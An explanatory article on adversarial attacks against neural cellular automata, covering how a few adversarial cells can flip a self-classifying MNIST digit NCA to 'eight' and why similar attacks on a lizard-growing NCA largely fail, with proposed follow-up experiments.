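# Adversarial cells that hijack neural cellular automata

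## How neural cellular automata work and where they can be attacked

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state in steps. Every cell follows the same rule, which determines its next state only from its current state and those of its neighbours. John von Neumann and others studied such systems from the 1940s, and John Conway's Game of Life made them widely known in 1970. For most of that history, people wrote the rules by hand and watched what the grid did. Searching every possible rule for a useful one is infeasible because even with two states per cell and a 3×3 neighbourhood there are 2⁵¹² rules, as Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) note in *A New Kind of Network?*, a review of the field.

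A neural cellular automaton (NCA) reverses the procedure. The researcher chooses the result, and training finds a rule that produces it. The rule is a small neural network, and every cell runs the same copy. Alexander Mordvintsev of Google, who told Quanta Magazine (2025) that he "wanted to reverse this process", introduced the design with Randazzo and colleagues in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020). NCAs were first used to model biological growth and have since been applied in very different fields. *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata*, a survey by Lemke, Ihm and colleagues (2026), found 396 relevant papers, with a shift towards medical imaging, where very small models are useful.

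No cell in an NCA has access to the whole grid or controls the other cells. The grid's overall behaviour results from numbers that neighbouring cells read from one another, so a few cells that send the wrong numbers might be able to change the result for the whole grid. Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* on two trained systems. One grows a picture of a lizard. In the other, the cells form a handwritten digit and must converge on a single label for it.

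### One step of the update

In the standard model, each cell's state is a vector of 16 numbers. Four are visible and give the red, green, blue and alpha (opacity) values of one pixel. The other twelve are hidden channels with no preassigned meaning. Training determines how cells use them as memory and as signals to their neighbours.

Each step begins with perception. Each cell applies three fixed filters to each of the 16 channels, over the 3×3 block centred on it. The identity filter returns the cell's own value. Two Sobel filters, which are standard in image processing, estimate how steeply the channel's value changes from left to right and from top to bottom. The resulting 48 numbers are the cell's only input, so it doesn't receive its coordinates or the values of any cells beyond its eight neighbours.

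The 48 numbers then pass through a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer of 16. The weights come to 6,144 in the first layer and 2,048 in the second, so that with the biases the whole rule has a little over 8,000 parameters. Later work varies the size. In *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026), for instance, the hidden layer is only as wide as the perception vector. The 16 outputs are increments, which the cell adds to the state it already has:

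sᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ(t) + mᵢ(t) · f(Nᵢ(t); θ)

Here sᵢ(t) is the state of cell i at step t, Nᵢ(t) contains the states in the 3×3 block around it, and f combines the perception filters and the network, with weights θ. The factor mᵢ(t) is a random switch. In the original model it is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so about half the cells keep their old state at each step. Mordvintsev and colleagues added the switch because updating all cells at once requires a global clock, which a self-organising system should not rely on. The exact probability seems to matter little. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) trained lizard patterns at probabilities from 0.1 to 1.0 and found training unstable only at 0.1.

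After the addition, the program applies the alpha rule. A cell is mature if its alpha exceeds 0.1. Mature cells and their immediate neighbours count as living and may change, while the program sets all 16 numbers to zero in every other cell. It checks this before and after each update, and a cell must pass both times. A pattern can therefore grow only from its edge outwards, as cells next to mature ones raise their own alpha above 0.1.

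An attack's effects spread at most one cell per step, and more slowly when half the updates drop out. They reach distant cells only through the cells in between, each of which recomputes the signal with its own rule. Cells can still influence distant ones. In lizards of about 500 living cells, Masumori and colleagues found that the states of different cells remained correlated out to about 20 pixels, even though each cell perceives only one pixel away. Although the model had been trained to absorb damage, wiping out a patch of cells moved the state of the whole collective away from its usual course, and it returned gradually.

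### The growing NCA

The first of the two systems starts from a single seed cell in the middle of an empty grid. The seed's alpha and hidden channels are 1, and everything else is 0. The program runs the rule for a random number of steps between 64 and 96, then computes the loss as the squared difference between the visible channels and the target picture. It backpropagates this loss through all those steps to adjust the weights. The network's final layer starts with weights of zero, so an untrained rule leaves the grid unchanged.

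Mordvintsev and colleagues trained three versions. "Growing" is the name of both the whole family and its simplest member, which can be confusing.

The "growing" version is trained only as the last paragraph describes. Its training doesn't cover what happens after step 96, and when it runs for longer, some patterns grow uncontrollably, some decay and a few happen to stay stable. In *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata*, Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues used a lizard and a butterfly trained this way. The lizard decayed at about step 200, and the butterfly vanished at about step 120.

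To train the "persistent" version, the program keeps a pool of states from earlier runs, usually 1,024 of them. Each round of training draws a small batch from the pool, runs it for another 64 to 96 steps and puts the results back. In every batch, a fresh seed replaces the worst sample so that the rule can still grow the picture from a seed. The rule is therefore also trained on pictures it has already finished, which it has to leave unchanged. In dynamical systems terms, the target becomes an attractor, a state that the system moves towards from nearby states and then stays in.

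The "regenerating" version is also trained on damaged patterns. Before the run, the program blanks out circular patches in part of the batch, and the rule must then restore what is missing. *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation* (2026), which follows the same procedure, damages three samples of eight. Persistent models often regrow lost parts to some extent without this training, but regenerating models do it much better, especially near the centre of the pattern.

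Spitznagel and Keuper tested repair on networks that could each grow five different emojis, measuring the share of lost picture quality that a model regained after damage. A model with the Sobel filters of the original design regained 85 per cent, while one that also took input from beyond the 3×3 block regained 98 per cent. The second model was larger, with 71,000 parameters to the Sobel model's 8,000, but size does not seem to explain the difference, since a still larger model confined to the 3×3 block regained 86 per cent. Without the pool, models drifted or collapsed instead of recovering.

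This training makes attacks harder. A persistent or regenerating rule pushes the grid from nearby states back towards the lizard, whether damage or an attacker caused the deviation.

### The digit-classifying NCA

The second system comes from *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2020). MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28×28 pixels. A cell is alive if its pixel is brighter than 0.1, so the image, not the rule, determines which cells are alive. If the digit is a 3, the living cells form the shape of a 3, and each of them has to output "3".

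Each cell's state in this model has 20 channels. One holds the brightness of the cell's pixel and never changes. Nine are hidden channels for communication. The last ten are class channels, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the cell's answer is the digit whose channel has the highest value. Perception uses learned 3×3 filters because they did better than the fixed Sobel filters. The whole rule has fewer than 25,000 parameters.

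A cell in the middle of a stroke can't determine which digit it belongs to without information passed from cell to cell. Randazzo and colleagues swapped the digit during training so that cells had to keep using this information. If the model only had to classify a digit once, a single wave of information from the edges inwards and back might be enough. In a swap, the program erases the cells that are not part of the new digit, adds the missing ones, and leaves the cells that the two digits share unchanged. The states of the shared cells still contain the old answer, which they must now correct. When a 1 turns into a 7, the surroundings of most cells in the long stroke stay the same, but all the cells in the stroke must switch their answer based on signals that reach them through several neighbours. The trained model makes such a change within a few steps, even when a person redraws the digit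 by hand.

Getting all the cells to agree was harder than getting most of them right. Randazzo and colleagues tracked accuracy, the average share of cells with the correct answer, and total agreement, the share of digits in which every cell gives the same answer. Their first model used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. At step 200 its accuracy was 95.3 per cent, but total agreement had fallen from a peak of 77.9 per cent to 66.2, and some cells kept flickering between labels. They attributed this to cross-entropy rewarding ever larger values in the winning class channel, which makes the numbers cells pass to one another keep growing after the class has been decided. They changed the loss to the squared distance from a fixed target (1 for the right class, 0 for the other nine) and added a little random noise to the updates. Accuracy at step 200 stayed at 95.3 per cent, and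 total agreement rose to 88.1.

Even in the better model, the cells fail to reach full agreement on roughly one digit in eight when there is no attack, so some wrong answers on an attacked grid would have occurred anyway.

### What an attacker can change

An attacker can change the rule that some of an NCA's cells run, change the states of all cells, alter the input, or make cells fail.

Randazzo and colleagues (2021) changed the rule of some cells by training a second network of the same architecture, from random initial weights, to run in a minority of adversarial cells. They froze the weights of the original cells. The approach draws on adversarial reprogramming of ordinary neural networks, in which the attacker leaves a network's weights unchanged and designs inputs that make it do a different job.

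A global state perturbation applies one fixed operation to the state of every living cell at every step, without changing any cell's rule. Randazzo and colleagues compare it to a medicine that acts on the whole body rather than one delivered to a single spot. It requires slight influence over every cell, whereas the adversarial-cell attack requires complete control over a few cells.

The input is open to attack mainly in the digit-classifying NCA, where the drawing determines which cells live and what their pixel channel contains. An unusual drawing can be enough to cause errors. When Randazzo and colleagues joined a 6 and a 9 into one shape in 2020, the cells of the 6 classified themselves as a 4, and the labels oscillated without settling. A growing NCA's only input is its seed, so there is no further input to tamper with once the pattern has grown.

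Cells may also stop working or send accidental errors. This resembles the damage used to train the regenerating version, but that damage only sets the states in a patch to zero. The rule stays in place there, so the cells can live again as soon as their neighbours grow back towards them. A faulty cell that never updates again leaves a permanent hole, and the training does not include permanent holes.

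Of these four, the adversarial cell has the most indirect task, as the update formula shows. An original cell's next state depends on its present state, the random switch, the frozen weights θ and the states in its 3×3 block. The adversarial cell cannot influence the first three. It can only change its own state, which is one of the eight neighbouring states that the original cell reads, so that the frozen network computes a different increment than it otherwise would.

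In the growing NCA, a cell perceives its neighbours only through the two Sobel filters, because the identity filter reads only the cell itself. A neighbour directly to the left or right counts twice as much as a diagonal one in the horizontal filter but not at all in the vertical one, while a diagonal neighbour counts equally in both. Because the filters take differences, two adversarial cells with identical states on opposite sides of an original cell cancel each other out. The digit-classifying NCA learns its filters, so this cancellation may not occur there.

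Adversarial cells can also exploit the alpha rule, again through cell states. A mature adversarial cell keeps the empty cells around it alive, which gives them a chance to grow. Killing original cells is harder, because a mature original cell counts as living whatever its neighbours do and dies only if its own rule lowers its alpha.

An adversarial cell can change more than its immediate surroundings only if the original cells pass the effect on. They do so if the states it has pushed them into make them push their own neighbours the same way. In a successful attack, cells still running their original rule therefore cause most of the change.

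### Persuading and replacing

"Hijacking" now covers two different outcomes. In one, the original cells stay in place and keep their weights but end up showing another colour or class. This can be called persuasion, meaning only that the same network received different inputs and computed a different output. The adversarial cells of Randazzo and colleagues stay in place throughout, so any effect they have on other cells must be of this kind. To check for it, one can hide the adversarial cells and look only at the original ones, because a grid in which 60 per cent of the cells are adversarial may look thoroughly changed even when hardly any original cell has changed colour or class. Global state perturbation resembles persuasion in that every cell keeps its original rule, but the altered numbers come from outside the grid and not from other cells.

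The other outcome is takeover, in which adversarial cells replace the original ones. Cavuoti and colleagues built a model with two types of cell, where the adversarial type can spread. They placed a 2×2 square of adversarial cells inside a finished pattern and trained them to occupy all of it. The adversarial cells alone produce the final picture, so it is not evidence of what the original cells could be made to do.

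The distinction also affects how to interpret the number of adversarial cells. If one per cent of the cells are adversarial and stay in place, they are still one per cent when the result appears, and the other 99 per cent have changed their output. Four adversarial cells that spread, like the seed of a growing NCA, may become several hundred by the end. Replacement still involves some persuasion, however. In the model of Cavuoti and colleagues, an adversarial cell cannot directly change an original cell's alpha value, so it has to present states under which the original cell's own rule lets that cell die.

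## Flipping a collective classification with a few adversarial cells

Adversarial cells that stay in place have worked best against the digit-classifying NCA. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, a small minority of these cells makes the others classify the digit as an eight, whatever the digit actually is. The same kind of attack was much less effective against the lizard-growing NCA.

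### Training the adversarial cells

Randazzo and colleagues gave the adversarial network the same architecture as the frozen classifier but started it from random weights. They trained it almost as they had trained the original, with three changes. The target label was eight for every sample. Each cell ran the adversarial rule with a probability of 10 per cent and the original rule otherwise, so the positions of the adversarial cells varied between samples. Training adjusted only the adversarial network.

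The update formula for a mixed grid is then:

sᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ(t) + mᵢ(t) · [(1 − aᵢ) · f(Nᵢ(t); θ) + aᵢ · f(Nᵢ(t); φ)]

Here aᵢ is 1 for an adversarial cell and 0 for an original one, θ denotes the frozen weights, and φ denotes the weights being trained. The loss compares the class channels of all living cells with the label "8". About nine tenths of the loss therefore comes from original cells, so a rule that makes only the adversarial cells output "8" hardly lowers it.

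Freezing θ doesn't stop the gradient from passing through the original cells. Backpropagation works out how a change in φ alters the state of an adversarial cell i, how that state alters the increment of a neighbouring original cell j, and how the new state of j alters the loss. For the shortest such path, and leaving out the random switch, the contribution is:

∂ℓⱼ/∂φ = ∂ℓⱼ/∂sⱼ · ∂f(Nⱼ; θ)/∂sᵢ · ∂sᵢ/∂φ

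The middle factor is the sensitivity of the original rule to one of its neighbours. The attacker needs the weights θ to compute it, so this method requires a full copy of the rule. Longer paths add one such factor for every cell in between. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, the program computes the loss after 20 updates of the grid, so the gradient can include effects on original cells almost 20 places away from the nearest adversarial one.

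Training converged in as little as 2,000 steps (weight adjustments, not grid updates), about a hundredth of what the original model needed. There are at least two plausible reasons, which the experiment does not separate. The adversarial rule is always trained to produce an eight, so it doesn't have to recognise any shapes. The frozen rule can also already display an eight and bring neighbouring cells into agreement, so the adversarial rule only has to produce states that trigger this behaviour.

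### How many cells it took

Most of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image are background. *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013) puts the average number of non-zero pixels at 150. In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the background averages 81.3 per cent of the image, which leaves 147 pixels. Slightly fewer cells are living, because the faintest pixels don't count as living. On a typical digit, 10 per cent of the living cells is about 14 or 15 adversarial cells, and 1 per cent is one or two.

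Randazzo and colleagues report that far fewer adversarial cells than the 10 per cent used in training are often enough, and they show digits that flip with 1 per cent. The 1 per cent result matters more than the one at 10 per cent, where 15 adversarial cells are scattered over the strokes and most original cells have one next to them or two places away. At 1 per cent there are only one or two adversarial cells, with at most 16 neighbours in total, so around nine in ten original cells, or more, have no adversarial neighbour. If the whole digit shows an eight, most of its cells must have switched in response to signals from other original cells.

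The researchers did not train a new rule for the sparser setting. The adversarial rule was trained where other adversarial cells were usually close enough to reinforce its effect, but it still worked with almost no reinforcement. A rule trained with 1 per cent adversarial cells might do better.

The attack's success rate is unknown. The results at 10 per cent and 1 per cent, and those for the later removal of the adversarial cells, appear as example images or videos, described with words such as "often" and "most". An interactive demonstration lets readers draw a digit and place adversarial cells, which gives an impression of how easily the label changes but doesn't measure how often it does.

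A count of flipped digits would also have to account for real eights, which show the target label without any attack, and for digits that contain no adversarial cells. If each of 147 cells independently has a 1 per cent chance of being adversarial, 23 per cent of digits contain none, and a raw success rate would include those as failures. The images are good evidence that one or two cells can flip a digit, but they can't support an estimate of how many digits are vulnerable, or a comparison between, say, thin 1s and broad 0s. The experiment also has only one target, so it doesn't show whether a false 1 would spread as easily as a false 8.

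### How a false signal travels

Suppose the digit is a 3, all its cells show "3", and one cell in the lower curve starts running the adversarial rule. This cell can't change the brightness of its pixel, so its neighbours still read the true drawing. It can only pass false information through the hidden and class channels.

At the next step, each neighbour that updates applies its learned filters to its own 3×3 block, where all but one of the states still fit a 3. The frozen network treats a neighbour with a different rule like any other, because its training included no such neighbours. Training even rewarded strong responses to a few deviating states, because after the digit was swapped, they were often a cell's only evidence that its label was out of date.

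The neighbour's increments now move its hidden and class channels towards those of a cell in an eight. One increment doesn't have to be enough, because the adversarial cell sends its signal at every step and the increments add up. Once the neighbour's state has moved far enough, the cells beyond it begin to switch too. A cell two places from the adversarial cell switches even though it reads only original cells, which all run the correct rule. Randazzo and colleagues call these relaying cells "unaware". Even a perfect check of its neighbours' rules would not protect such a cell, because the error is only in their states.

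Signals from the rest of the 3 push in the opposite direction. Cells at the boundary between the two labels receive both kinds of signal, and the 8 label spreads only where the frozen rule gives more weight to the signals for 8. It remains unclear what the adversarial cells send to achieve this. They could lower the loss either by reproducing the states of cells in a real 8 or by settling on values that never occur in a normal digit but to which the frozen rule responds strongly.

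A few MNIST digits consist of separate pieces, and *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* keeps these digits in the data even though cells in different pieces cannot exchange information. An adversarial cell in such a digit can therefore flip the classification of at most its own piece.

Wrong signals alone do not usually overturn a collective decision. Singh (2026), in *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, studied a ring of 50 cells that had to agree on whether more of them had started as 1s or 0s. In some runs, a block of 30 per cent of the cells used a different signalling code. All cells ran the same rule, but where the two codes met, each cell read its neighbour's hidden channels in a shuffled order and its vote with the sign reversed. As the codes grew further apart, agreement took longer and became slightly less accurate. The final votes of the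 two groups differed only mildly, and the block did not determine the other cells' answer. On a two-dimensional grid, disagreement persisted in a pocket around the block.

The comparison with the digit attack is loose. A block on a ring has two ends, so only four of Singh's 50 cells had a neighbour with the other code, and the task had two possible answers where the digits have ten. Those four cells are still a much larger share than 1 per cent, and the reversed votes were actively misleading. But nobody had optimised these wrong signals to produce a particular result. The digit attack probably succeeded with one or two cells in large part because it used the gradient to find signals that suit the frozen rule.

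### Taking the adversarial cells out again

In a further test, Randazzo and colleagues let the original cells run alone for 200 steps, by which point they have normally settled on a label, and then introduced adversarial cells. Overturning an existing agreement is harder than tipping an undecided grid, but the adversarial cells did so in the examples. After the researchers removed them at step 400, most digits went back to the correct label, but some did not.

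The recovery is surprising because, by step 400, the original cells have been exposed to false signals for 200 steps, and in a fully flipped digit their class channels all indicate an eight. No cell stores its earlier answer, so the correct label can only come from the drawing, which the attack never changed. Each cell still has its own brightness value and still perceives which of its neighbours are missing, and the original rule works out the label again from this information.

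It can do so because the training on swapped digits that made it vulnerable also taught it to correct a wrong label. Spitznagel and Keuper measured this correction in their own 23,000-parameter version of the classifier. In the model trained with squared error, 97.0 per cent of cells were correct just before a swap at step 150, and 96.4 per cent were correct at step 449, long after the swap. They tested no adversarial cells, but their result confirms that this type of model can recover from a wrong label held by nearly all its cells once the false signals stop.

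For most digits, then, the false eight is not a stable state of the original rule. The drawing keeps pulling the cells back towards the correct label, and the adversarial cells have to keep signalling to prevent it. Randazzo and colleagues draw the same conclusion. A brief injection of false states would therefore affect these digits only briefly. The test removes all adversarial cells at once, so it doesn't show whether maintaining an eight takes as many of them as establishing it.

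It is less clear why some digits never recover. Some shapes may have two stable labels, in which case a temporary attack would change the label permanently. A 3 whose curves almost close is similar to an 8, and once all its cells show an 8, the signals they send each other might outweigh the influence of the drawing. *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* offers some support for this, since it describes how the original model's labels swing between two competing attractors on unusual handwriting.

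But the adversarial cells may also have driven the hidden channels to values far outside those that occur after an ordinary swap, from which the original rule never learned to recover. Other digits may be ones the model gets wrong even without an attack, or they may have needed more time. Telling these cases apart would require selecting the digits with a correct label at step 200, following them for much longer after the removal, and checking whether the surviving cells keep showing an eight or some other wrong digit.

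### The source of the method

Adversarial reprogramming, the model for the digit attack, comes from Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. Most attacks on image classifiers try to cause a mistake, such as taking a cat for a computer. Elsayed and colleagues wanted classifiers to do a different job altogether. They used six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and put a small image from the new task in the middle of a large frame of coloured pixels:

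X_adv = X̃ + tanh(W ⊙ M)

X̃ is the small image padded to full size, W contains the trainable values of the frame, and the mask M is 0 where the small image goes and 1 elsewhere. The attacker, who has access to the network's weights, adjusts W by gradient descent. The same frame then surrounds every image. A fixed table translates the network's answers. For example, when the task is to count squares, the first ten ImageNet categories stand for the numbers one to ten.

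With the right frame, the photograph classifiers counted squares with at least 97.6 per cent accuracy. They correctly classified 95 to 97.5 per cent of unseen MNIST digits and 59 to 69 per cent of small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Shuffling the digits' pixels made almost no difference, so the attack did not depend on any resemblance between digits and photographs. A network trained on adversarial examples, a common defence, was about as easy to reprogram as an ordinary one.

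Elsayed and colleagues also tried networks with random weights. Only one of the six came close to its trained counterpart on digits, with 93 per cent; the others reached between 10 and 45. This would suggest that an attacker benefits from what the target has learned, one of the two possible reasons the adversarial cells trained quickly. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazic, 2022) weakened that evidence by showing that random networks are also susceptible if their batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network, start from suitable values. The earlier failures may have had more to do with badly scaled numbers than with the networks' lack of training.

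Like adversarial reprogramming, the digit attack leaves the network frozen, gives the attacker access to its weights, and uses a single trained intervention that has to work on every input. Its goal is much more modest, because the adversarial cells push every digit towards the same answer, while a reprogrammed photograph classifier has to give different answers for three squares and for seven. In this respect the cells resemble the "adversarial patch", which Elsayed and colleagues mention as a forerunner. The patch is an image that makes many classifiers report one fixed object, such as a toaster, when someone places it in the camera's view.

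In a linear model whose input consists of data x̃ and a program p, the output is v₁·x̃ + v₂·p. The program only adds a constant, which can favour one class but can't change how the model treats the data, so real reprogramming needs a nonlinear network. Getting every digit classified as an eight, by contrast, takes little more than a strong enough constant bias, although that bias has to spread through many nonlinear cells. A full counterpart to the 2018 attack would be a set of adversarial cells that made the other cells classify each digit as, for instance, the next higher number. The always-eight experiment gives no reason to think this would be equally easy.

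The frame around a photograph is fixed before the network processes it in a single pass, whereas an adversarial cell acts at every step and reads its neighbours first. It can therefore send one signal before they switch their classification and another afterwards. It also controls far less of the system. In the square-counting task, the frame took up more than 98 per cent of the picture, though smaller frames also worked, with lower accuracy. The cells of a digit also have memory, so they carry their altered states into later steps even after the attacker has gone, while a photograph classifier starts afresh with each image.

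An attacker can also disrupt an NCA by changing its input. *Image segmentation via Cellular Automata* (2020) describes an NCA that marks which parts of a photograph show a pet. An optimised change to the pixels in one region made the model detect a pet that wasn't there, and also altered the labels of some cells outside that region. This is only one example image, but it suggests that communication between cells can spread a local disturbance whether it starts in the image or in a cell. Comparing the photograph with the original would reveal the changed pixels, but inspecting the input would not reveal adversarial cells, because they leave the drawing of the digit unchanged.

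## Changing a grown pattern with adversarial cells that stay in place

Changing the lizard proved much harder than flipping a digit. The second experiment in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* applied the same method to the growing NCA, with the aim of producing either a lizard without a tail or a red lizard instead of a green one.

### Removing the tail

In the tailless attack, each cell inside the outline of the target had a 10 per cent chance of being adversarial. All other cells ran the original rule, so the tail contained no adversarial cells. Without this restriction, adversarial cells in the tail could have lowered the loss just by turning transparent. On a lizard with about 500 living cells, the size that Masumori and colleagues reported, 10 per cent of the cells outside the tail is just under 50.

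To stop the tail from growing, adversarial cells near its base must have states that make the original cells respond as they would at a finished edge of the body. Adversarial cells in the head and legs follow the same rule, but there it must leave the picture unchanged. The only information the rule has about whether a cell is near the tail comes from the states of neighbouring cells.

Randazzo and colleagues show six runs of one trained rule, each with the adversarial cells in different random positions. Sometimes the tail disappeared, sometimes it only shrank, and sometimes the whole pattern became unstable. Chance differences in placement could account for much of this. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cells around the base decide whether the tail grows. On average two of them are adversarial, but in 12 per cent of lizards none are, so the attack controls no cells where it needs them.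 Six runs are too few to test this idea. Training this attack took many more weight adjustments than training the digit attack, and the result was still worse.

### Turning the lizard red

With 10 per cent adversarial cells, the red attack failed completely and the original cells kept their normal colours. One possible reason was that the frozen rule could not produce red, since the green lizard has no red regions. The rule had learned to raise the red channel for the white markings on the lizard's back, but only when the green and blue channels were also high.

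Randazzo and colleagues raised the proportion of adversarial cells to see whether any attack could work, and one did at 60 per cent. The lizard looked red in the early stages of growth. At step 500, they paused the video and hid the adversarial cells, which showed that a handful of the original cells were red.

This proves that some inputs make the frozen rule produce red, but not how far the influence reached. At this proportion, about 200 cells of a 500-cell lizard would be original, and the researchers don't report how many of those turned red. An original cell inside the body has almost five adversarial neighbours on average, and the chance that it has none is below 0.1 per cent. The red cells may therefore all have responded directly to adversarial neighbours, without the relaying that the digit attack needed when only 1 per cent of cells were adversarial.

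The red lizard became very unstable when the simulation ran for longer than in training. It was also unstable with 20 to 30 per cent adversarial cells, apparently under the same rule that worked at 60 per cent. At these intermediate proportions, the adversarial cells could disrupt the pattern but not steer it.

The update formula suggests why. For a red lizard to stay as it is, the increments must be close to zero in both kinds of cell:

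f(Nᵢ; θ) ≈ 0 for every original cell i, and f(Nⱼ; φ) ≈ 0 for every adversarial cell j

Training can adjust φ to meet the second condition, but the first depends on the frozen weights θ, which learned to produce small increments around a finished green lizard. If they don't also produce small increments around some red arrangement, the original cells keep changing and the adversarial cells have to compensate at every step. Any remaining error accumulates, and the training loss doesn't penalise errors that appear after the last training step. The digit classifier, by contrast, already has settled states that show an eight, at least on drawings of eights.

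### Why the attack has more to do here

The correct output for each cell of the lizard depends on the cell's position, whereas an adversarial rule for digits can signal "8" everywhere. The tailless attack has to suppress growth at the tail and preserve the rest of the lizard, while the red attack has to change the colour across the body without losing the shape.

The frozen lizard rule is also less helpful to an attacker. It has never produced a red body, and it was trained on damaged patterns to regrow missing parts, including tails. Cavuoti and colleagues, whose adversarial cells spread and replace the original ones, found it easier to turn the pattern red than to remove its tail. With cells that stay in place, removing the tail was easier. Red is therefore not a difficult colour for an NCA to learn, and the frozen rule in the original cells is more likely to be what hinders the fixed-cell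 attack.

The Sobel filters could add to the difficulty. Identical states on opposite sides of a cell cancel out, so surrounding an original cell with uniform red gives it no information about the colour. The adversarial cells have to create differences across its 3×3 block that make the frozen network add red.

### The "trust" explanation and its rivals

Randazzo and colleagues suggest instead that training on swapped digits made the classifier's cells more reliant on continuous long-distance communication, or more "trusting" of it. Lizard cells, by contrast, never have to turn a finished pattern into a different one.

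Taken literally, "trust" is a misleading word for a fixed set of weights, but the idea can be made measurable. One could slightly change the state of cell i on a settled grid and record how much the state of a distant cell j has changed T steps later:

Rᵢⱼ(T) = ‖∂sⱼ(t + T)/∂sᵢ(t)‖

If this explanation is right, values should be larger in the digit than in the lizard at the same distance. Lizard cells could still respond to distant signals, since they need them during growth and repair. An attack during growth should therefore work better than one on a finished lizard. The red attack's early success is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that the attack became unstable outside its training period.

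*Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals* (Stovold, 2023) provides better support. Stovold trained growing NCAs to change colour in response to a signal. He added a read-only channel to the cell state and sent the signal by setting this channel to 1 in a single cell for a single step. During training, the target image changed colour whenever the signal arrived. The grown pattern, a heart or a gecko, then switched between green and red, up to 28 times in informal tests. The response took longer when the signal arrived outside the region used in training, and failed when the signal was too far away.

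So a growing NCA can reorganise its whole body in response to one cell if its training requires this. But Stovold's NCA had also learned both colours, which the frozen lizard had not. Its behaviour could reflect practice in switching, knowledge of the second pattern, or both. The digit and lizard attacks have the same problem, because several things differ between them at once:

| | Digit attack | Lizard attack |
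|---|---|---|
| Wanted output | The same label in every cell | Colour and opacity that depend on position |
| Output already learned by the frozen rule | Yes, on drawings of eights | Not for red; tailless only as damage to repair |
| Success | The "8" channel is the highest of ten | The picture looks like the target |
| Perception | Learned filters | Own state and two Sobel filters |
| Living cells | Fixed by the drawing | Determined by the cells' alpha values |
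| Steps before the loss in the original training | 20 | 64 to 96 |
| Training of the adversarial rule | As little as 2,000 weight adjustments | Many more |

The lizard may appear more resistant than the digits partly because its attack has to pass a stricter test. A digit cell counts as flipped as soon as its value for "8" narrowly exceeds the others, whereas a lizard cell pushed halfway from green to red is still the wrong colour.

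Too little training is a weaker explanation. *Changing static properties*, an online supplement to the work of Cavuoti and colleagues, attributes the fragility of their red-lizard attack to the small number of weight adjustments it needed. But the fixed-cell attacks show the opposite relationship. The digit attack trained quickly and still worked with far fewer adversarial cells than in training, while the tailless attack had much more training and remained unreliable. More training might still have improved the red attack at 10 per cent.

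The number of steps before the loss is computed may also affect stability. In *Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata* (2023), NCAs learned to imitate a chemical reaction that forms maze-like patterns. Rules became unstable more often when they were trained with short intervals between comparisons with the data, and longer intervals improved their behaviour on unfamiliar starting patterns. This would favour the lizard rule, but some of the reported failures occurred at intervals of two and six steps, so the result may have little bearing on the difference between 20 and 64.

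### How to separate the explanations

A first test would need hardly any new models, because the notebook that accompanies *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* includes a classifier trained without swapped digits. One could train adversarial cells against it as before, with the same target and number of weight adjustments. If "trust" learned from the swaps makes the usual classifier vulnerable, this one should resist much better once it has settled on a label. If its label changes just as easily, that would be evidence against the explanation.

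The reverse test would keep the usual classifier and change the target, for example to an eight in the upper half of the digit and a three in the lower half. The cells would respond to distant signals as much as before, but each cell's target label would depend on its position. If the attack failed at 10 per cent, that would suggest that the original attack succeeded largely because its target was uniform.

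Separating practice in switching from knowledge of the target takes four lizards with the same architecture:

| | Never switches colour once grown | Switches colour on a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Has not learned red | Green only | Green and blue |
| Has learned red | Green or red, depending on the seed | Green and red |

The next step would be to try to turn a finished green lizard red in each model, using adversarial cells that have no access to the signal channel. Both lizards in the right-hand column should be easier to change if practice in switching matters, and both in the bottom row should be easier if knowledge of the target matters. The experiment would measure the share of original cells that are red while the adversarial cells are hidden, averaged over many placements and tracked well beyond the training period. Runs without adversarial cells would show how often the lizards change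 colour by themselves.

### NCAs that know many patterns

Randazzo and colleagues suspect that growing NCAs trained on a variety of patterns would be easier to hijack. This is plausible because such an NCA uses the same weights for every pattern, so something else must determine which one it grows. If that information is in the cell states, adversarial cells may be able to change it. They would also push the grid towards a pattern that the frozen NCA can maintain, which may not have been true of the red lizard.

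Nobody appears to have tested this with adversarial cells, although several later models grow many patterns. The most suggestive evidence again comes from Stovold, who trained one NCA to grow hearts and geckos in three colours each, with the seed encoding which one to grow. When it ran past the 200 steps covered by training, the patterns tended to disintegrate, sprout one of the other patterns or turn into one. For instance, a blue heart sprouted a green heart and then became red. Some decay was to be expected because the model was not trained to keep patterns stable, but the decay often produced another pattern that the model had learned.

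In a further test, Stovold trained a single NCA on 16 geckos that differed only in which legs they had. When he removed legs from grown four-legged geckos, the NCA repaired the damage within 40 to 50 steps, but often produced a different gecko from the original. He concluded that the cells had not kept the information from the seed and that the current shape determined what grew back. An adversarial attack on such a model might only need to succeed briefly, because the frozen rule would then maintain the altered gecko. Most hijacked digits, by contrast, recovered once the adversarial cells were gone.

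In *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022) trained one NCA of about 10,000 parameters on ten emojis. A second small network turns the chosen emoji into a vector, which the program adds to the hidden channels of every living cell at each step. The grid can change from any of the ten emojis into any other. However, the two networks were trained together and the signal reaches every living cell, so this isn't a hijacking by a minority of cells.

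The same researchers also trained a salamander to move in chosen directions and then let only some of its cells update at each step. With 75 per cent of cells updating, it moved and roughly kept its shape, and with 25 to 50 per cent it still moved slightly in the right direction. The selection changes at every step, so even at 25 per cent, a cell has a 99 per cent chance of receiving the goal at least once in 16 steps. The result therefore doesn't show that a fixed minority of cells can control the pattern.

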